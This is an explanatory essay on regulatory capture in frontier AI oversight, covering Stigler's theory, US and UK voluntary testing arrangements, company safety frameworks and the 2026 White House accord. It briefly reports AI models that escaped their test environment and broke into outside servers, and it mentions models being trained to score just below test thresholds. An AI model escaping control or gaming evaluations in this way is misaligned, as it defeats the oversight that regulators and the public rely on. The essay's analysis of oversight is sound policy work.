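# Government and industry in AI safety regulation: regulatory capture, self-regulation and political pressure

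## What is regulatory capture, and who checks frontier AI today?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026, a handful of companies build the strongest ones, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the United States. Before each release, governments want to know whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, and whether the safeguards against such uses work. Much of what they know comes from the companies. Developers run most of the tests and keep the models on servers they control, and in the United States and Britain government testers get access under voluntary agreements that the developers negotiate. The standard worry about such an arrangement is regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shifts rules or regulators towards its own interest and away from the public's. The term needs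 some care because people also use it for almost any rule they dislike.

### Stigler's theory

Most discussions of capture go back to the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit, rejecting the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. The article describes the mechanism of regulatory capture, although, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, it never uses the phrase.

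Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion to five firms and costs each of 300 million people $5. The public loses $1.5 billion, so the country is $500 million worse off, and informed citizens would reject the rule in a direct vote. But each firm stands to gain $200 million, and can sensibly spend many millions on lawyers, lobbyists and campaign donations. For a citizen, an evening spent learning about the rule is worth more than the $5 at stake. Citizens could pool their money, but those who didn't contribute would benefit just as much from defeating the rule, and five firms can solve that problem far more easily than 300 million people can. (Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), the online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.) A legislator who votes against the rule antagonizes five rich firms and gains almost no votes, because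 $5 is too little to affect how people choose a representative.

Stigler expected industries to ask for protection from competitors more often than for cash, because new firms can claim a share of a subsidy. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not approved a new trunk carrier since 1938.

The most detailed evidence in the article concerns trucks. By the early 1930s they were taking freight from the railways, and every state limited their size and weight. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where railways mostly hauled freight over long distances, on which trucks competed poorly. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana protected the railways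 more openly, allowing a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

That is decent evidence that railways shaped truck regulation, but weak evidence for a claim about regulation "as a rule". Stigler conceded that the results of his other statistical study, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, were not robust. A later assessment in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

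Stigler mostly had in mind industries that seek regulation, but for safety rules the reverse case, in which firms resist regulation, is often more relevant. Suppose a testing requirement would cost five AI developers $1 billion and be worth $5 to each of 300 million people. The country would gain from it, but the same imbalance of effort would now favour the firms that want to stop it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in early 2024. Most of the interviewees feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none, whereas public debate had focused on large companies seeking strict rules, such as licences, to keep out rivals.

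Later economists examined the agency itself. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed models with three tiers: a legislature, an agency that works for it, and a firm that the agency supervises. The firm knows things that the legislature does not, such as its true costs, and the agency's job is to find them out and report them. The firm gains if the agency stays ignorant or keeps quiet, so it has a reason to offer officials future jobs, feed them selected information, or threaten them. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes Dal Bó's distinction between a broad and a narrow sense of capture. In the broad sense, capture is any process through which special interests affect what the state does. In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies that should control them. The broad sense is too wide to be much use here, since it would cover a patients'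 charity that persuades a ministry to adopt a better drug rule.

### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, of Harvard Business School, wanted a testable account of regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they complain that "good stories, rooted in elegant models" too often stand in for evidence. By their definition, regulation is captured when it consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in full in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*).

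Carpenter's chapter in the book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, therefore sets out a standard of proof. Whoever alleges capture must say what the public interest was, show that policy shifted away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about. If a government testing body dropped a test of models' hacking skills after a developer complained about it, an investigator would need to establish what the testing was for and that the public was worse protected without this test. They would also need to show that the complaint caused the decision, and that the body's own engineers had not already found the test to be faulty.

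Evidence that seems to prove capture often fails this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would come to share the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one person with a stake in the matter predicted it.

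The same caution applies to rules that an industry likes. Once large American textile firms had met a federal standard on cotton dust, they stopped asking the government to change it. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss list other reasons why a rule might survive unopposed: inertia, the many points at which American politics can block a change, or public support. A rule can also serve the public and favour big firms at once. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the example of US drug approval, given by Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies bear that cost more easily than small ones. A drug company's support for the requirement is therefore weak evidence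 that patients would be better off without it. Likewise, an AI developer's support for mandatory testing does not show that regulatory capture has occurred.

Defining the public interest is the hardest part. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, so that capture means policy that serves industry at the expense of the statute's purpose. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of the book, notes that Carpenter separates capture of an agency from capture of the statute behind it, and measuring policy against a captured statute cannot reveal that the statute was captured. Voluntary AI testing has no statute that spells out what the tests must achieve. Wei and colleagues' expert interviews produced 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, so an investigator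 could use it as a standard, though not a detailed one.

Carpenter's standard is demanding and will miss real cases, because evidence of intent tends to be in private emails and meetings. A failure to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. Carpenter also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong, so a partial case can still be informative.

Other researchers apply a much weaker standard. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) sets out 27 patterns of "corporate capture" and reports 249 instances of them in 100 articles about four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Such a count can show that companies were actively trying to influence policy, but not how policy would have turned out without that influence, which Carpenter's standard requires.

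### Corruption, weakness and politics

Capture need not involve anything illegal. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, a 2026 paper on AI policy analysis, lists the usual routes to capture as gaps in expertise, the movement of staff between agencies and firms, and the power to set the agenda. An official who hears only from the industry's engineers, and sincerely believes them, may help the industry as much as one who takes a bribe.

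A weak regulator is not necessarily a captured one. An agency may fail because it has too few inspectors or because the legislature gave it too little power, and if industry played no part in this, the failure is not capture. Wei and colleagues make this point, and they also exclude industry influence that leads to no harmful outcome. Some influence is useful, since companies know things that regulators need to learn.

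In political interference, the pressure comes from elected officials or their appointees, who may want to reward an ally, punish a critic or get something from a company that no law requires. Stigler also wrote that the state may single out an industry "to be used for alien purposes". Political interference can overlap with capture. If a company persuades a minister to call off an inspection, it has used politics to capture the regulator. If the minister threatens the company over an unrelated quarrel, the regulator loses independence even though nobody has captured it. Placing a testing body under closer political control to protect it from companies may therefore replace capture with political interference.

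### Why AI looks prone to capture

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, which Metcalf understands as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. According to Dickinson's summary, the argument rests on rapid innovation, the information gap between firms and regulators, and the concentration of resources.

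AI changes so quickly that a regulator's knowledge soon goes out of date. A drug regulator can spend years studying a molecule that will not change, but after an AI regulator has spent a year getting to know a model, the developer will probably have replaced it. The quickest way for the regulator to catch up is to ask the developer.

Dickinson divides the information gap into two parts. The first is that agencies struggle to hire. In April 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, described a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise and blamed uncompetitive pay. The second is that even a well-staffed agency would not know how firms tune their systems in practice or weigh one risk against another. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* that regulators rely on technical expertise that the regulated firms are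 often best placed to produce. Dean Ball, a policy writer sceptical of a central AI regulator, thinks that deferring to firms in this way is hard to avoid (Ball (2025), *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*).

The result may be information capture, which occurs through the regulator's dependence on the industry for facts, expertise or evidence. It can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a testing body asks a developer which dangers to test for, and the developer's engineers honestly suggest the ones they have studied most. The tests will then miss whatever dangers the engineers overlooked. Because nobody intended this result, it is not strictly capture by Carpenter's standard. But the public is just as exposed to those dangers, and a government that guarded only against deliberate influence would not prevent it.

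Stigler conjectured that more concentrated industries can invest more in campaigning for legislation, and few industries are as concentrated as frontier AI.

On the other side, Ball points out that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades. Ball also notes that many other groups have reasons to pressure an AI regulator, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, whose incomes AI may threaten. Stigler's own results suggest that organised opponents matter. Veterinarians, who sell to a well-defined group of livestock farmers, obtained licensing later in states where livestock was plentiful. AI companies may therefore face organised resistance over jobs or copyright. Such resistance seems less likely over rare disasters, because a good rule would benefit everyone rather than a particular group.

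All this gives reasons to expect capture but does not show that it has happened. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think it had happened in the United States by early 2024. Their view has limited weight now, because the country had little AI regulation to capture at the time and most of the present arrangements came later.

People also disagree about how to respond to capture. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence. Carpenter and Moss are suspicious of this kind of step, because critics who allege capture so often demand that the government abandon a rule or agency it could reform. Relying on general law has a particular drawback for frontier models, because courts mainly act after someone has suffered harm, while testing a model before release is meant to allow earlier action.

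### Who checks frontier models

Governments can choose among several ways of overseeing an industry, which differ in who writes the rules and who enforces them.

| Form | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Main consequence of a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company or industry | The company or industry | Damage to reputation | A company safety framework, in which a developer says which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold |
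| Negotiated agreement | Company and government together | A government body, within the access agreed | The arrangement may end | A testing agreement for AI models |
| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body, with a government agency's approval | The industry body, under the agency's supervision | Fines or expulsion from the trade | The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission |
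| Binding rules | A legislature or agency | A government agency | Fines, or orders to change or withdraw a product | The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models |

Under pure self-regulation there is no regulator to capture, because the company makes the decisions itself. Capture can still explain why a country has nothing stricter. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that industry might seek a policy limited to self-regulation. In the lower rows of the table, the government has more power, and companies have more reason to try to influence how it uses that power.

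Three public bodies do most government work on frontier models in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for dangerous abilities and helps develop standards for measuring them. It has no general legal power to make a developer hand over a model, so it relies on testing agreements.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body that tests models and studies how well their safeguards work. It too needs developers' consent to access models before release.

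The EU AI Office, within the European Commission, supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers, including those that refuse to cooperate. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can impose such penalties.

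## How do voluntary testing agreements work?

In the United States, developers give the government access to unreleased models under agreements that five of them have signed with CAISI since 2024, and under the August framework, a review procedure the White House added in the summer of 2026. The government has not published the text of either, so outsiders know the terms from official announcements, a presidential order, a lawsuit, and news reports that rely mostly on unnamed sources.

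### From the 2024 agreements to the August framework

Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in the first such agreements, which its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

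The memoranda carried no penalties. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasts them with SB-1047, a state safety bill California was then considering, under which violations would have been costly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of the federal agreement that it was "important that this happens at the national level". A company may sincerely think that one national tester is better than fifty state ones, but it would also prefer a tester that cannot fine it.

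On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The changes made in the renegotiation are unknown. NIST wrote of "safety risks" in 2024 and of capabilities and risks related to national security in 2026. This change in language could reflect new politics more than new tests, but only the agreements themselves could show whether it does.

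NIST deleted the May announcement within days. Hadas Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN article, that the White House had asked it to because of an executive order President Trump was about to sign. An early draft of that order went much further than the final one. It proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release and formal authority for the government to evaluate frontier models, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, worried that the order might weaken America's advantage in AI.

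The version Trump signed twelve days later, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, offers developers a voluntary review of up to 30 days. Under one clause, the section on frontier models cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit. The order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design the review and consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. It does not mention CAISI or explain how the new review fits with the five agreements CAISI already had.

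The agencies had 60 days, and they met the deadline. The result is the August framework.

### One model, from training to release

Suppose an American company is training a closed model, meaning one that it keeps on its own servers and lets customers use over the internet. The model turns out to be unusually good at hacking.

The government has no role during training unless the company invites it. The order lets developers share models that are still under development, but Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that at a White House meeting on 4 August, officials encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible. Late sharing makes sense because developers keep changing a model until late in the process, and results from an early version may not hold for the finished one. But it also means that nobody in government examines the model while the company's own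 staff are already running it. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework's secrecy, recounts the incident. A review in the last month before release would come too late to prevent an accident of that kind.

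Under the order, the NSA's director then decides whether the review covers the model, after consulting several other officials and using a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, of what the model can do in cyberspace. The law firm Jenner & Block points out in *New AI Executive Order* that the order doesn't specify how the benchmark works, and that the benchmark may depart from older federal thresholds based on the computing power used in training. According to Axios, the framework itself defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. Hadas Gold found a lot of confusion inside AI companies about which models the government would review. A developer that is unsure can ask, but because the procedure is voluntary, it can also decide not to, and then the NSA's director may never make the decision.

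The framework exempts open models, meaning those whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download and run. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the policy, and Axios reported it separately from its own sources. The order contains no such exemption, so officials must have added it while writing the framework.

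The exemption makes little difference for Chinese open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was never going to be the right tool for them, since it depends on companies that want the US government's goodwill. The exemption is harder to defend on safety grounds for American open models. If testers find a serious problem in a closed model after release, the developer can switch the model off or repair it. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, so a check before release is worth more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. The best defence of the exemption is that open models do not match the top American closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, but this defence gets weaker whenever the gap narrows.

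Under the order, the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that receive the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Most accounts, such as O'Brien's for the Associated Press, instead describe the window as the month before public release. If our company plans to give the model to these partners on 1 March 2027, the government's window opens on 30 January at the earliest, and the public may wait until well after 1 March. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered the government five days would be within the order's terms. CAISI's agreements may allow more time, but the announcements don't specify a number of days.

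According to Axios, the model sits in a high-security environment during the review, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. These conditions matter to developers, who don't want government computers to become the easiest place to steal their models. Officials from several offices take part, with no single agency in charge. CAISI's agreements divide the work a little more clearly. CAISI runs the evaluation, testers from elsewhere in government may join, and an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, gives regular feedback. Hadas Gold reports that some officials want to send the testing through the NSA, while others say that only CAISI has the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would get in the way. There is no public information on which agency would prevail if the two disagreed about a particular model.

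The testers then need to know which version of the model they have. A released model comes with safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block them. Testers need to test the model with the safeguards on, to see what an ordinary user could get out of it, and with them off, to see what it is capable of and therefore what a criminal could get by finding a way around them. In May 2026 NIST wrote that developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. This is generous access, but "frequently" implies that developers don't always provide it and that the choice is theirs. Neither the order nor any of the reports on the framework address this.

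The range of risks covered has narrowed on paper since 2024. The first agreements concerned safety risks in general, while CAISI's 2026 announcement concerns national security and the order's benchmark measures only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might therefore stay below the order's threshold, unless the framework's broader phrase about national security risks covers it. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements. It is unknown whether anyone in government tests for AI agents that escape their developer's control, as OpenAI's did in July. Protect Democracy makes this lack of information one of its main complaints, because companies and independent evaluators working on the same problem cannot tell whether they are duplicating the government's work.

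After the tests, the developer learns at least some of what the testers found. The order directs agencies to share their benchmark assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the agencies have a lot of discretion. Other parts of the government can learn of CAISI's findings by taking part in the evaluations. The public sees very little. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and by November it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The order also requires nondisclosure terms, which protect the company's trade secrets, but it is not known whether they would also stop a tester from warning the public about a dangerous model.

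The company and the government together choose the trusted partners. Some details emerged in October 2026, when the government had to list the records it was withholding from Protect Democracy. The list includes 28 records, nearly all of them emails, in which officials told AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government says it is withholding them because the partners' names derive from confidential customer lists. Apparently, then, a developer sends in a list of its customers and officials clear some or all of them. Both the criteria and the names are secret. The earliest of these messages dates from 25 June, about five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were approving partners before they had settled the procedure.

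If the testers report that a model can break into well-defended networks and that its safeguards are easy to get around, nothing in the order allows them to stop the release. The company can repair the safeguards, wait, restrict the model to trusted partners, or release it anyway. CAISI's announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements", and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) cites blog posts in which both companies described concrete security improvements that followed from tests by CAISI and UK AISI. This is evidence that testing without legal force can make models safer. But a developer has good reason to fix a security hole once it knows where the hole is, so the improvements are a poor guide to what would happen if the testers asked for a three-month delay while a rival was about to release its own model.

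The company would also have to consider what the government could do outside the framework. Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models. *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a legal analysis published by Mondaq, suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. One of the most important unknowns is whether officials may use the results of a voluntary test to justify a compulsory order. The executive order calls for limits on how the government uses its access, but those limits are secret.

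### The secrecy of the framework

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), although an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete and would not describe it. The document was unclassified, but the official reportedly said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day the White House went through it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Fortune, 2026).

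Smaller companies and open-source developers were generally left out of these conversations, according to Ashley Gold's 2026 Semafor report, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The exemption for open models partly explains this, since developers have less need to see rules that do not apply to them. But the exemption does not help a small company whose closed model might cross the threshold next year. That company would then have to deal with a procedure that its largest competitors had already read and commented on.

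On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold parts of it, but want to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They also warn that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could "enable regulatory capture".

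The three companies could have bent the framework towards their own interests, but by Carpenter's standard of proof, the known facts establish only that they had the opportunity. To find out whether they used it, an investigator would need to compare the draft they saw with the version that came out afterwards, and read their comments. All of this is secret, so the charge of capture cannot be proved or refuted.

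Secrecy is much easier to justify for the hacking tests than for the rest of the framework, such as who conducts the review, whether and how a company can appeal, and what happens after a bad result. If developers knew the exact tests, they could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a published list of dangerous abilities might interest attackers. The order already deals with these risks by classifying the benchmark separately.

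Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies. It filed its request on 7 August, sued on 1 September, and two weeks later narrowed the request to four categories of records. On 30 October the government withheld everything it had found, 30 records totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government did so despite an agreement between the two sides in September. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Bot Mutiny lists the national security exemption among the grounds for withholding it. That exemption protects classified information, so its use here is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

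The framework was still unpublished in early November 2026, even though six companies had signed the September accord, a separate set of voluntary commitments to the White House.

### The case for voluntary testing

Still, voluntary agreements have advantages, and the first is speed. When CAISI completed its fortieth evaluation, Congress had passed no general law on AI safety. The agencies wrote the August framework in two months. Someone who thinks dangerous models are already arriving has good reason to prefer imperfect tests now to better ones after several years of legislation and lawsuits.

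Some tests also require knowledge of classified information. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave Hadas Gold the example of testing whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. A private auditor cannot check this, because the auditor does not know what is classified. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, where people who do know can review the model's answers. This is a strong argument for having government testers, but not much of one for keeping testing voluntary, since officials would have the same knowledge if the law required developers to cooperate.

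Defenders of the arrangement also value its flexibility. A law that defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it would become outdated if someone found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less. The NSA can change its benchmark without waiting for Congress, and NIST says it drafted CAISI's agreements to keep up with rapid advances in AI. But flexible terms can be loosened as easily as tightened, and outsiders can't see which has happened. CAISI has already renegotiated its first agreements without telling the public what it gained or gave up.

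The remaining argument for voluntary agreements is that they encourage cooperation. Developers now give testers unreleased models with the safeguards removed, and let their engineers work alongside the testers. A company under a legal order might hand over only the minimum, route every question through its lawyers and challenge the order in court. Even if the company lost, the model would be out of date by then.

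Mandatory testing would plausibly reduce companies' cooperation with the government, but it is unclear by how much. In 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, it also "worked closely with the White House", according to Hadas Gold. Anthropic is only one company, and it had strong reasons to want friends in government, but its case shows that a developer can sue one part of the state and cooperate with another. Companies' current cooperation is also not entirely due to goodwill. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". If companies cooperate partly because they fear what the government might otherwise do, a clear legal duty to submit to testing would replace one kind of pressure with another, and might reduce cooperation less than defenders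 of voluntary testing expect.

### Access by agreement in Britain

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent, and has done some of its work on American models with CAISI. In 2024 the US institute promised to consult UK AISI on feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two bodies together ran the tests that led to the 2025 security improvements. The terms on which companies give UK AISI their models are no easier to inspect than CAISI's.

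The larger difference between CAISI and UK AISI is in their capacity to test a model once they have access to it. In August 2026 CAISI had roughly 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year. UK AISI had three times the staff and a much larger budget, and Hadas Gold describes it as widely regarded as a world leader in AI testing. The difference matters a great deal when the testing window is 30 days or less, because a larger team can try more ways of getting around a safeguard in that time. UK AISI has built a stronger reputation without legal powers, which suggests that CAISI's lack of them does not explain all of its weaknesses.

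Britain's position is more fragile in one respect, because most frontier developers are American and the June order gives the US government access first, followed by the trusted partners. According to Axios, it was unclear in August whether any foreign government would qualify as a partner. If Britain does not, UK AISI will get a model only if the developer separately agrees to provide it and the US government does not object.

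## Do AI companies write their own safety rules?

A government test covers the last few weeks before a model's release, and the developer is free to ignore the result. Outside that period, how the developer handles danger depends largely on its own safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first such frameworks in 2023, before any law required them. Critics conclude that AI companies write their own safety rules.

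The argument is that a company decides which abilities would make a model dangerous and how strong an ability must be before extra precautions apply. Its staff design the tests and judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. The company can also revise the rules. An outside inspector can therefore check only whether the company followed its own rules.

Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that completes 60 out of 100 hacking tasks, and its new model completes 65. The company could add the safeguards. It could also swap some tasks for harder ones, so that the model completes only 50, or raise the threshold to 70. An inspector who checks the company against its own policy would find it compliant in all three cases, although only adding the safeguards makes anyone safer. The changes might be honest, since the old tasks may have become a poor sign of real danger, but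 the inspector has no independent standard for judging whether they are.

Such an inspection still has some value, because it can catch a company that skipped its tests or lied about them. The argument also depends on every one of its steps being true. If a law sets which dangers count, or an official can overrule the company's judgement, the inspector can hold the company to a standard other than its own. The argument may therefore apply to only some arrangements.

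### A threshold at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies a model's hacking capability as "High" if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

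OpenAI's staff decide what "reasonably" and "sufficiently" mean in the company's framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first publicly acknowledge doing so.

OpenAI has already made a large revision to its framework. The first version, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion, meaning the risk that a model could change people's beliefs on a dangerous scale. The 2025 version dropped that category, and OpenAI said it would handle the risk through other policies. The change may have been sensible, but OpenAI didn't need anyone outside the company to approve it.

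### The September accord

The September accord leaves nearly all of this freedom in place. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and apart from the signatures it fills one page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

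1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer wants) during training and use. They should cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
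4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and oversees the repairs.

Under the second and third commitments, the test is whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If OpenAI intended its controls to catch only models that can break into a bank unaided, an auditor could confirm that they did, but would have no basis in the accord for objecting that the threshold was too high.

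Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The accord, which Trump also signed, is a form of self-regulation and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

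The accord originally had no dates either. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

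These dates are an improvement, because anyone can see in January whether a company has named an auditor. But the auditor may start work a month before the standards exist, and has no deadline for finishing. A board committee could therefore meet on time and review compliance without a finished audit. The standards are also internal, so each company can apparently set its own minimum.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the accord. Ashley Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, cites a source who said that Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before. If the reports are right, a regulated company wrote the rules itself. By Carpenter's standard of proof, that would show that the industry acted and probably show its intent, but not that policy moved away from the public interest as a result. Trump already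 opposed federal AI legislation, and without the accord there would probably have been nothing in its place.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Brookings Institution, a think tank whose donors include the signatories Google and Meta, published the piece. Wheeler is mostly right. The accord does fix part of the scope, because a signatory with no controls for biological threats would be breaking its word. But it leaves companies to decide the scale, meaning how dangerous a model must be before they act, how hard the tests should be, and how much the auditor gets to see. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also finds a loophole in the auditing clause, though Desai runs a firm that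 sells AI assessments.

The administration defended its approach partly on principle. The vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that safety and innovation do not conflict. That may be true over the long run, since customers avoid products they distrust, but it is less convincing when a company must choose between delaying a model and falling behind a rival.

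Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei defended the accord more modestly, as a start. Its text concedes that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. On the day of the signing, however, Trump promised that the government would not support calls for "guardrails", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NPR also noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. The accord's main addition may be the board committees and auditors at companies that lacked them.

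### What California and New York require

California went further a year earlier with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with its own safety framework.

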